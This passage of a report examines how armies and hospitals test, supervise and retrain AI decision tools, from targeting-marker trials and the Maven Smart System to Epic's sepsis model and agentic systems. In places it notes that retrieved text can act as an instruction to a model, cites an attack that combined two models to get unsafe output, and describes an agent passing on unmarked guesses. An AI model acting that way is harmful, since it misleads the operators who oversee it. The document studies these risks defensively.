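| Freedom of choice | [sufficient freedom of choice] to affect its behaviour | Analysts can accept a mark but not reject it |
| Ability to change the system's behaviour | [sufficient functionality] to do so, and a way to limit its effects, for example by time, area or permitted action | Nobody can switch off marking around a village |
| Time to decide | [sufficient time] to understand the situation, decide and act | Marks reach the artillery before the analyst has looked |
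| Understanding of the situation | information for a [sufficiently accurate] picture, including of any period when the system will act unsupervised | The screen leaves out nearby farm buildings |
| Understanding of the system | information for a [sufficiently accurate] understanding of the system's state | Nothing shows that the video has frozen |
| Ability to predict | information to predict its behaviour with [sufficient accuracy] | Analysts don't know that errors rise at dusk |

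Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as a statement that is unambiguous, testable or measurable, and necessary for the product to be acceptable. "Sufficient time" does not meet that definition until someone specifies a number, which they leave to each project. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that buyers should set explicit, testable and contractable requirements before inviting bids. They also want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. Otherwise, suppliers may have to rebuild a finished product at great expense.

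### Filling in one blank

Suppose the army wants to save time by having the tool pass each mark to the artillery automatically unless an analyst cancels it first. The army still has to decide how many seconds the tool should wait. The numbers that follow are invented.

In a trial with 40 marks arriving an hour, analysts cancel 55 percent of the wrong marks within 20 seconds, 80 percent within 45 and 97 percent within 90. The artillery says it can accept a delay of up to 90 seconds. The requirement can then read: "With up to 40 marks an hour, the system shall wait 90 seconds before passing on a mark, and analysts who have completed the standard course shall cancel at least 90 percent of wrong marks in that time."

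The acceptance test has to show, with a limited number of cases, whether a design meets the 90 percent threshold. In each test in the table, a design that catches exactly 90 percent of wrong marks has less than a 5 percent chance of passing.

| Wrong marks shown | Misses allowed | Chance that a design catching 97 percent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 41% |
| 61 | 2 | 72% |
| 103 | 5 | 91% |

The smallest test would reject a good design more often than not, so a supplier would be right to object. The largest test is fairer but needs more people. If each analyst judges five wrong marks, and answers from the same analyst have a correlation of 0.1, the evaluators need about 145 wrong marks and 29 analysts to match 103 independent cases.

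If the artillery could wait only 45 seconds, analysts would catch 80 percent of the wrong marks and no value in the blank would be acceptable. The army would have to require an analyst to confirm each mark, or find a way for analysts to decide faster. Boardman and McNeish describe the alternative as *nominal* control, in which a person is included mainly to satisfy a policy but lacks the time, understanding or means to affect what happens. A project team that left the words "sufficient time" in its contract might discover only after fielding the system that analysts had too little time.

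One remaining weakness is that the supplier controls the software while the army chooses and trains the analysts, so the two sides have to agree on the course and the test footage beforehand. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the contract also settles who answers for which failures. Another weakness is that a system could meet the time requirement but fail the one for understanding, since analysts can cancel marks promptly without knowing why the tool made them. Boardman and McNeish offer the requirements as examples and don't report any military accepting a system because it met them. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the NATO group identified 17 possible methods for ensuring control, from design guidelines to organisational training, and stresses that no universal solution exists.

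### Interface choices

Many findings call for a change to the screen, where the advice is less precise. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit written by researchers at the University of Southern Denmark with 49 people from technical, military, legal and other fields. It covers nine stages of a system's life, from before development to retirement. At each stage, the project asks whether people can understand and foresee what the system does, decide on a suitable action in time, and act in a way that affects how the system is used.

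For interfaces, the project recommends involving users in the design, offering several courses of action, and showing the data that led the system to select a target. It also warns against overloading people with information. Extra options and data can add to that overload, so a trial can help show how much to include. If analysts who see the data behind each mark reject more tractors wrongly marked as targets but need twice as long, the designers might show the data only for doubtful marks.

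The project's contributors also say that an interface is more predictable if it does not change constantly. That is a reason to release small improvements together, even when the developers could release a new version every week. The practices are recommendations from experienced people, gathered through surveys, interviews and workshops. The project has not measured whether organisations that follow them have fewer accidents.

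### Tactics: from habit to procedure

Users often find a way around a fault before anyone asks them to. Suppose that during the marking trial a few crews start looking at each doubtful vehicle from a second angle. They wrongly confirm 3 of 40 tractors, compared with 12 of 40 for the other crews. Taking a second look could become one of the unit's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the agreed ways it uses its equipment.

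The crews that thought of taking a second look may be more skilled than the others, so before writing the habit into a manual, evaluators can test it on randomly chosen crews in the next exercise. They also need to measure how long it takes. If a second look takes four minutes, targeted trucks will sometimes escape, so the draft manual should say when to use it, for instance when farmers are working nearby and no friendly unit is under fire.

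Armies already share such habits in writing. In the Field Artillery Association's *Innovation and Experimentation*, which is not about AI, officers describe practices that worked during two rotations at the US Army's National Training Center so that other brigades can repeat them. An essay about what works spreads ideas quickly but tends to leave out units that tried the same thing and failed. A write-up about an AI tool should at least include the software version, because an update could make the habit useless.

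Other findings lead to limits on how a system is used. Boardman and McNeish list situations in which a person can't supervise a system in real time. An enemy may jam the link, the system may have to react too fast (as in defence against incoming missiles), or there may be too many systems to watch or too much information to absorb. In such cases, commanders can exercise control beforehand by limiting when and where the system operates and what it may do, and by setting conditions under which it must stop.

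The limits should match the conditions that evaluators have tested. If the marking tool has been tested only in summer daylight, an initial order might allow it only to suggest targets, in one wooded sector, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset. Later trials can justify widening each limit separately. The AutoPractices Project similarly warns against assuming that a system trained mainly on data from one region will work elsewhere.

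A limit can be an order or a software setting. Software applies the limit even when everyone is tired, but it may also block a commander who has a good reason to make an exception. An order is more flexible but easier to forget. The NATO group's requirement that users be able to constrain a system by time, area or action supports the software option, although designers have to build that function before a brigade can use it.

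The AutoPractices Project also suggests slowing the pace of decisions and having several operators review a targeting decision. A second reviewer may add less safety than expected, because both reviewers are probably looking at the same misleading picture. If each misses 20 percent of wrongly marked targets and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4 percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 12 percent. A brigade should therefore test paired review before relaxing any other safeguard because of it.

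### The Maven Smart System and Scarlet Dragon

The best public account of how exercises changed a military AI system is about the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its Maven Smart System, a product of Project Maven, collects data from satellites and other sensors, uses image recognition to help soldiers find targets, and sends fire requests up the chain of command. The corps developed its version through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. According to the US Department of War, these began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters and now take place three times a year.

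*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on interviews with participants and a visit to a June 2023 exercise. Developers worked in 90-day cycles that ended in exercises, which progressed from simple simulations to units firing live rounds at practice targets. The corps gave developers goals instead of fixed requirements, and its commander judged progress by how efficiently the unit handled targets, so better procedures counted as much as better software.

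In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed. Because the developers were close at hand, the soldiers took the problem to them, and they improved the algorithm across different conditions. The soldiers could otherwise have adapted by distrusting it in bad weather. Probasco gives no error rates from before or after the change.

There is less evidence that tactics changed. Probasco writes that leaders could use the cycle to develop the unit's operations alongside the technology, but doesn't describe any specific procedure that changed, and describes the system as working within accepted Army doctrine. The corps says that with about 20 people it matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Sensors, communications and much else have also changed since that war, so the comparison can't isolate the effect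 of the software or of the procedures. Probasco also set out to study a success, and programmes that ran similar cycles and failed might have looked much the same to the people running them.

### Training: choosing what to teach

Errors from a trial are a good starting point for a training course, but some don't need a lesson. These results for the marking tool are invented.

| Error | Times | Likely cause | Response |
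|---|---|---|---|
| Took a tractor for a truck at dusk | 24 | The two look alike on the screen | A lesson with dusk clips now, close-ups later |
| Overlooked a truck that had no mark | 18 | Analysts stopped searching once marks appeared | Practice on footage with planted misses |
| Cancelled the wrong mark | 15 | Two buttons are too close together | Move the buttons |
| Relied on a frozen picture | 2 | Nothing shows that the video has stopped | An alert, and a short drill |

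The frozen picture is the least frequent of these failures, but training still includes a drill for it because it could lead a crew to shell a place that the trucks left ten minutes earlier.

The AutoPractices Project would also teach people to check the system's output against other sources, recognise their own over-reliance, and follow set steps when the system fails. It also proposes training to keep people from losing the skill that the tool replaces, which for the analysts would mean regular sessions without the tool. These topics matter because a trial reveals only the errors that occur during it.

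Instructors can test a lesson the way evaluators test a tool, by giving the dusk lesson to half of a class and then having everyone judge the same new clips. They should count the real trucks that trainees reject as well as the tractors they accept, because the lesson may only have made people more suspicious. Repeating the test three months later would show how much trainees had retained.

The evidence for the design also depends on the analysts' training. The NATO group's example requirements refer to an "appropriately trained human", so if the army later cuts the analysts' course from five days to one, the 97 percent figure in the worked example no longer applies to them. The group also lists a requirement for training environments in which people can learn how the system behaves, and where it fails, under the conditions they are likely to meet.

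The US Army is building courses for the Maven Smart System. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) describes plans for an eight-hour practical course for operators, lessons for officers at the staff college and eventually a single training plan. Future instructors had a week of training in February 2026. Mike Clowser, who leads the operator training plan, says the Army is hurrying because the system is being fielded quickly. According to the U.S. Army's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills*, participants in one instructor course brought real problems from their units to class.

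Experience from units is therefore reaching the classroom, but neither article connects a lesson to an error measured in a trial. Stenson's account concentrates on using the system and doesn't mention teaching operators when it is likely to be wrong, though the course may well do so. Public records that trace a change in a course or doctrine to a trial result, with figures from before and after, are still hard to find for any military AI system. Units may keep such records privately.

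### Debriefs

After fielding, debriefs replace the trial as the main source of findings. Boardman and McNeish recommend that debriefs examine both how the technology performs and how people use it. They consider debriefs particularly important just after a system enters service, and again whenever developers retrain the model or a unit takes the system to a new environment. The AutoPractices Project suggests adding logs of the targeting process and something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would keep a record of events before a malfunction.

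Debriefs can introduce errors into a model if developers train it on users' decisions without checking them first. In the earlier worked example of reliance, analysts accepted 84 of the tool's labels, of which 12 were wrong. If developers added all 84 to the training data as correct, one in seven of the new examples would reinforce the tool's mistakes. The AutoPractices Project recommends reviewing feedback data before using it for updates, and not applying lessons from one setting directly to another.

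People also have to be willing to report errors. An analyst who expects a reprimand for confirming a tractor as a target will probably not mention one she nearly confirmed, and instructors lose a useful training example.

### Fixing the system or training around the fault

The main advantage of fixing a fault over training people to work around it is that the fix reaches every user and does not fade, whereas people forget lessons, get tired and move to other jobs. But training can start next week, while a new version of the software takes months and may introduce new faults that testers have to find. Some faults also cannot be fully fixed, since no detector will tell every truck from every tractor. Training also helps people deal with errors that nobody predicted.

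The choice between teaching users to handle a fault and fixing the software depends heavily on how long the system will stay in service. In an invented example, a fault causes 100 errors a year, each costing 1 unit. A lesson costs 4 units a year and prevents a quarter of the errors. A software fix costs 50 units, arrives after nine months and prevents 90 percent of the errors from then on. If both are used, the instructors drop the lesson once the fix arrives.

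| Response | Total cost, one year of service left | Total cost, three years left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 300 |
| Lesson only | 79 | 237 |
| Fix only | 128 | 148 |
| Both | 113 | 133 |

With one year left, the lesson alone costs least. With more than about a year and a half left, it is worth doing both the lesson and the fix. These calculations give every error the same weight. If an error could kill somebody, the army should also consider not using the tool at dusk until the fix arrives.

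Budgets push organisations towards training even when fixing the system would be better. The programme office usually pays for a fix, while hundreds of units share the cost of a lesson without being consulted. A lesson can also shift the blame to the analyst. Once the course includes ten minutes on tractors at dusk, an investigator can say that the analyst should have known. Boardman and McNeish cite the researcher M. Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control.

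Trial data give operators some protection from unfair blame. If 18 of 24 trained analysts accept the same wrong mark, an analyst who later accepts it in service is behaving normally, and the cause is the design. If only one of the 24 accepts it, there is more reason to examine the analyst's own work. Always blaming the designers would also be unfair, because operators can be careless.

Boardman and McNeish also report the philosopher Steven Umbrello's argument that control over design is more stringent than control during use, because an operator who can intervene may still not understand why the system behaves as it does. The argument is persuasive for faults that designers can foresee, but weaker for situations that only people on the spot can judge, such as a farmer who has parked beside a column of trucks. There, the analyst needs both a usable cancel button and the training to know when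 to press it.

If an army decides to train people to work around a fault because the fix costs too much, it should record who made that decision and on what evidence. After an accident, investigators can then examine that decision as well as what the analyst did in the final 90 seconds.

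## Why evidence from one stage can fail at the next

A trial report describes how particular analysts used one version of the software on particular footage. The brigade that receives the tool a year later has other analysts, another sector and probably a newer version, so even a careful trial can mislead it. Armed forces publish little about how early results held up after fielding, so hospitals provide better evidence on this question.

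### How medicine tests AI in stages

| Medical stage | What happens | Equivalent for the marking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Offline validation | The model scores past patients' records | Tests on stored video |
| Silent evaluation | The model scores current patients, but clinicians don't see the scores | The detector runs on live video, but analysts don't see the marks |
| Early live evaluation | A few clinicians use the system to treat real patients | A user trial during real work |
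| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the system | An experiment with random assignment |
| Surveillance | Hospitals watch for harm in ordinary use | Monitoring after fielding |

Medical researchers follow reporting guidelines, which list what a published study must disclose. For years these covered offline validation and randomised trials but not the first small-scale use on real patients. In 2022 an international group including clinicians, engineers and regulators published DECIDE-AI to cover that stage, with 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones.

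Many of the items concern details that determine whether a result will carry over. Researchers should report how they chose and trained the users, which version of the system they tested, how data entered it and how users saw the output. They should also report how often users departed from the system's advice and why, and how users' performance changed with practice. Developers may modify the system during the study if the report gives the date of each change, the reason and any effect on results. A brigade with that information about the marking tool could see that the analysts in the trial had a full day's training and saw only summer footage.

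A study can meet every item in the guideline and still be poorly designed, because the guideline covers only reporting. It makes a comparison group optional because small early studies can rarely prove a benefit. It also leaves out users' trust and the interpretability of the output, for which the experts found no accepted measures. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* (2026), a review of AI in radiotherapy, argues that researchers should not wait for proof of a model's accuracy before recording how clinicians review and override its advice.

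### A sepsis alarm that missed two cases in three

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can trigger an alarm. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic's fact sheet for its sepsis prediction model gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 76 to 83 percent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 50 percent. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) measured an AUC of 63 percent on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of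 Michigan in 2018 and 2019.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 percent, according to NHLBI, a US government health research institute. It still raised alarms in 18 percent of all stays, so staff had to respond to alarms in about 6,900 stays to find 843 cases, roughly one in eight.

One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis of its model wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its early accuracy may have come from recognising patients whom doctors were already treating. Hospitals wanted a warning before treatment began, which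 is harder.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations at other hospitals with AUCs ranging from 47 percent, slightly worse than guessing, to 83 percent.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.

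| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Alarm threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alarms that were right at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given 83 to 86 percent, so this time the early figures held up reasonably well. The new version also beat the old one in all four systems. But the alarm threshold did not transfer between systems. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases.

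Even the 60 percent figure overstates the model's performance. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model warned of about 42 percent of all cases.

The two Michigan studies used different definitions of sepsis and different thresholds, so their detection rates are not directly comparable. The 2026 study did not measure whether patients did better, and it cannot show how the model performs in a hospital that skips the local tuning.

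Other research suggests that this case is not unusual. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review of AI for sepsis, reports that models with impressive accuracy in controlled research can perform inconsistently in practice, and names differences between hospitals in patients, care and data quality as causes. Studies of real use are also scarce in some fields. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (2025) found six studies that met its criteria among 5,987 search results.

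### Checking whether a result will carry over

Before relying on somebody else's trial, a unit can compare the trial's task, users, data and opponent with its own. The task may differ in ways that the headline figure doesn't show, as it did with sepsis. If the marking trial counted a truck as found whenever a mark appeared during a ten-minute video, the result is of little use to a battery that has to fire within one minute. Users may also react to the real system in ways that earlier tests didn't cover, as the test pilots did when they switched off DARPA's dogfighting AI.

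Evaluators can sometimes predict how a tool will perform on different data. Suppose the marking tool finds 92 percent of trucks in the open and 60 percent of those under trees. If 80 percent of the trucks in the trial were in the open, it found about 86 percent overall. In a sector where 30 percent are in the open, it should find about 70 percent. If it finds 69 percent there, the terrain explains the drop. If it finds 55 percent, something else is also lowering its performance, such as a different camera or a type of truck missing from the training data. Evaluators can make this calculation only if the trial report gives separate results for each condition.

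The medical comparison breaks down because an enemy, unlike an infection, can study the tool used to detect him. An enemy who learns that the tool misses trucks under trees will park there, and the tool's success elsewhere gives him a reason to do so. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, gives this as a reason for continuous testing. Callahan works for Scale AI, which helps the Pentagon evaluate AI models, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. A Red team that has read the trial report can look for such countermeasures in a wargame before the enemy finds them.

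### When the system itself changes

Hospitals could say which version of the sepsis model they were using. That is harder with an agentic system, because it can keep memories, choose its own sources and hand work to other agents. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing throughout development and fielding.

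Richard and colleagues asked in August 2026 whether existing test methods could fulfil such promises. They screened 26 public documents, mostly from US, UK and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices, each a distinct test or evaluation activity. They worked out what each method assumes about the system under test and compared these assumptions with seven properties of agents. They also interviewed a dozen specialists selected through personal contacts.

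The result was eight assumptions in four groups.

| Group | What testers assume | What weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | The range of possible behaviour has limits that testers can describe | Agents invent their own sequences of actions |
| | Testers can specify the inputs beforehand | Agents choose which sources to consult, and gain new ones |
| | Connections to other systems are fixed | Agents gain tools and platforms after approval |
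| Stability | Repeated runs sample the same process | Variation builds up from step to step, and memory persists |
| | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory accumulates and tools multiply without such a declaration |
| | The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder their priorities and find new actions |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict how the whole behaves | Agents pass work to one another in free text, and each may remember different things |
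| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to step in | Memory, shifting priorities, new actions, variation and delegation all make this harder |

One of their scenarios shows how evidence can become outdated without anyone noticing. An agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval force and passes it from one watch to the next. It includes its own inferences without marking them as such, so the relieving officer cannot tell a radar contact from a guess. The agent's behaviour now depends on memories that did not exist when testers examined it, but current practice does not prompt a retest because its version number is the same.

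Changing a system can make it less mature. Suppose a planning agent reaches TRL 8 and its developers then add a memory that lasts between sessions. Nobody has tried the new combination in a realistic setting, so the evidence may support only TRL 5, even though the product looks more advanced.

Adding a second component can invalidate a safety result in the same way. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output less than 3 percent of the time from each of two models alone, but 43 percent of the time by using them together. The attacker deliberately combined the models, so the figure doesn't predict how often a military system would fail, but the experiment shows that models can do well in separate tests and still produce unsafe output when combined.

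The review is an argument about methods, not a measurement. Richard and colleagues inferred most of the strain from descriptions of tests and agents, because little of the literature covers agents in service. Classified programmes may have solved some of the problems. The 240 practices come from public documents and do not show how many tests failed. The argument is strongest for agents that keep memories and gain tools, and hardly applies to a frozen image detector.

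### Narrower claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims in place of a broad one such as "the planning agent is reliable". Three concern specifiability. Testers can limit their claim to one role under stated conditions, much as makers of self-driving cars state the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for. They can judge every step that led to an answer, since even a sensible plan may involve an unauthorised step. They can also have software check high-consequence actions against fixed rules and block any that break them.

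Evaluators can use another language model to judge the steps recorded in long logs. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to sorting cases for human review than to certifying a system. Rewording a scoring rubric can change a judge's verdict. In one study, changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised the rate of false positives by up to 90 percent.

To establish that an agent's behaviour is stable, testers would have to distinguish real changes from ordinary variation between runs, trace those changes to their causes, and show that corrections reach every memory that contains the error. Correcting every memory is difficult because the agent may already have copied a false report into summaries and passed it to other agents.

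The remaining four claims cover agents working together. Testers need to measure the assembled system, observe the messages between agents, trace failures to their origin and detect behaviour that no single agent shows. Ordinary variation between runs can hide the effects they are looking for. According to work the review cites, seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than this variation.

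All ten claims depend on methods that are still immature, and many of the methods in the review come from preprints. None of the claims concerns supervisability, which Richard and colleagues set aside because it requires studies with human participants and a system stable enough for people to learn what to expect. User trials and experiments could provide the human studies, but analysts can't learn when to trust an agent whose errors change from week to week.

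### Which changes should send a system back

The matching rule must therefore apply to the system as it is now, whatever stage it reached earlier. The review identifies several changes that should prompt evaluators to re-examine the existing evidence. The table adds others and matches each change to a method.

| Change | Where to return | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Stored tests and simulation, then a short user trial if its mistakes have moved | Users have adapted to the old mistakes |
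| Lasting memory | Long simulated runs that start with full as well as empty memories | Some faults appear only after weeks of use |
| New information source | Simulation with planted false reports, and a wargame if an enemy can reach the source | A model may treat text that it retrieves as an instruction |
| New tool that can act | Simulation without real effects, then a supervised trial | A wrong answer can now become a wrong action |
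| Additional agent | Tests of the whole assembly | Results for the new agent alone don't cover how it works with the others |
| Different users | User trial | Training and habits differ |
| New region or season | Tests on local data, then limited live use | The old data may not represent it |
| Adapting opponent | Wargame with the real tool | Players can look for the next countermeasure |

A new model version may need a user trial even if it is more accurate. Suppose version 12 of the marking tool makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases, 8 at dusk and 2 in daylight. Analysts know this pattern, so they catch 70 percent of the mistakes at dusk but only 20 percent in daylight, and 4 remain. Version 13 makes 8 mistakes, 2 at dusk and 6 in daylight. If analysts keep their old habits, 5.4 remain. The team misses more mistakes with the more accurate model, and tests on stored video would not have revealed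 this.

Small changes should not trigger the full procedure. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing the *change control plan* from medical regulation. Under such a plan, the authority approves a limited range of changes in advance. For the marking tool, a plan might let developers retrain the detector on new footage as long as it passes a fixed set of tests, but require a new trial if they change what the analysts see.

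### An expiry date and an owner

Some changes happen without a declared event, so evidence also needs a time limit. According to *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists memo on Pentagon policy, there is no consensus on how often to retest a deployed model. A team can still calculate a starting point. Suppose a June trial found that the tool marks 88 percent of trucks, give or take 3 points, and the brigade needs at least 80 percent. If similar detectors have lost about a point a month in service, the lower estimate of 85 percent would fall to 80 in five months, so the evidence should expire in November. It could expire sooner, because a change of season or a new enemy tactic can cause a sudden drop.

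Each important claim could then have a short record:

- **Claim:** version 12 marks at least 80 percent of trucks in the northern sector in summer daylight.
- **Evidence:** the June trial, with results for open ground and woodland.
- **Expiry:** 30 November, or earlier if the model, the camera or the enemy's methods change.
- **Owner:** the brigade's intelligence officer, who can restrict the tool.
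- **If it expires:** analysts may see the marks, but the artillery may not fire on them.

The owner needs the authority to restrict the system and some independence from the people who want it in use, so a programme manager whose budget depends on the tool would be a poor choice. The last line is there because commanders would be tempted to extend the expiry date if their only options were full use and switching the tool off.

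The review recommends expiry conditions and named owners for uncertainty that tests cannot remove. These measures oblige someone to look at a doubtful result again, though they don't make it more reliable.

### What evaluators can learn only in service

Trials cannot easily reproduce long-term habits, rare failures, accumulated memories or real enemies, so evaluators have to keep measuring after fielding. They can, for example, field a system with a few units first and expand only if the results hold.

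Detecting a decline takes fewer cases than proving a small benefit, but someone still has to verify each one. A one-sided test at the usual 5 percent level needs about 70 verified trucks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent, and about 250 to detect a fall to 85. Running the test every week would give the team a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should set a stricter threshold or require a second failed test before acting.

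Analysts who check only the tool's marks will not find the trucks it missed, so the sample has to include footage without marks. A tool can also influence the records that evaluators use to judge it. Wong and colleagues warn that sepsis alarms may have led doctors to order more tests and antibiotics. Their study defined sepsis partly by those orders, so the alarms could have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect less likely. A brigade would have the same problem if it recorded every vehicle it shelled as a military truck because the tool had marked it as one.

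The hospitals also kept the old sepsis model running silently after the switch, which allowed a comparison on the same patients. An army could compare two versions of a detector in the same way, or run a new version silently before anyone relies on it. Running the new version silently puts nobody at risk from its errors but doesn't show how users would respond to its marks.

For agents with memory, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically running it on a sample of live inputs. If the two systems diverge by more than the normal variation between runs, the one in service has changed. The comparison can't show which is right, since the newer version may have learned something useful. The frozen copy still has an advantage over monitors that update their baseline for normal behaviour, which can adjust to a slow decline without raising an alarm.

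### The cost of constant retesting

The opposing worry is that this testing will cost too much and keep useful systems out of service. The Federation of American Scientists supports continuous benchmarking but says that evaluating advanced models can cost millions and that newer "reasoning" models are far more expensive to test. Callahan acknowledges that field data must reach developers without slowing operations.

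Any rule that slows updates can also do harm by leaving people with an inferior version for longer. In August 2025, about three years after Epic released the second version of its sepsis model, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first, compared with 95 on the second. Wong and colleagues found the new version better everywhere they tested it. They don't say why the other organisations had not switched, and testing may have had nothing to do with it.

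How much testing an update needs depends mostly on how much harm a faulty one could do. In this invented example, each week of delay allows 10 units of harm from errors the update would have prevented, and one update in ten contains a serious fault. A one-week check finds 70 percent of those faults, and a full six-week retest finds 95 percent.

| Policy | Expected cost if a fault in service costs 300 | Expected cost if it costs 3,000 |
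|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 30 | 300 |
| One-week check | 19 | 100 |
| Six-week retest | 61.5 | 75 |

The full retest is worth the delay only when a fault would cause a loss of more than about 2,000 units. A tool that suggests supply routes might therefore need only a one-week check for most updates, while one that can start a strike would need the full procedure. In the table, releasing at once is a poor choice in both cases, so concern about cost is a better reason to run short, targeted tests than to skip testing.

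Developers will also respond to whatever rule an army adopts. If every major change adds six weeks, they have a reason to describe changes as minor, or to save them up for one large release whose faults are harder to trace. Someone outside the team releasing the update should decide whether a change is major or minor.
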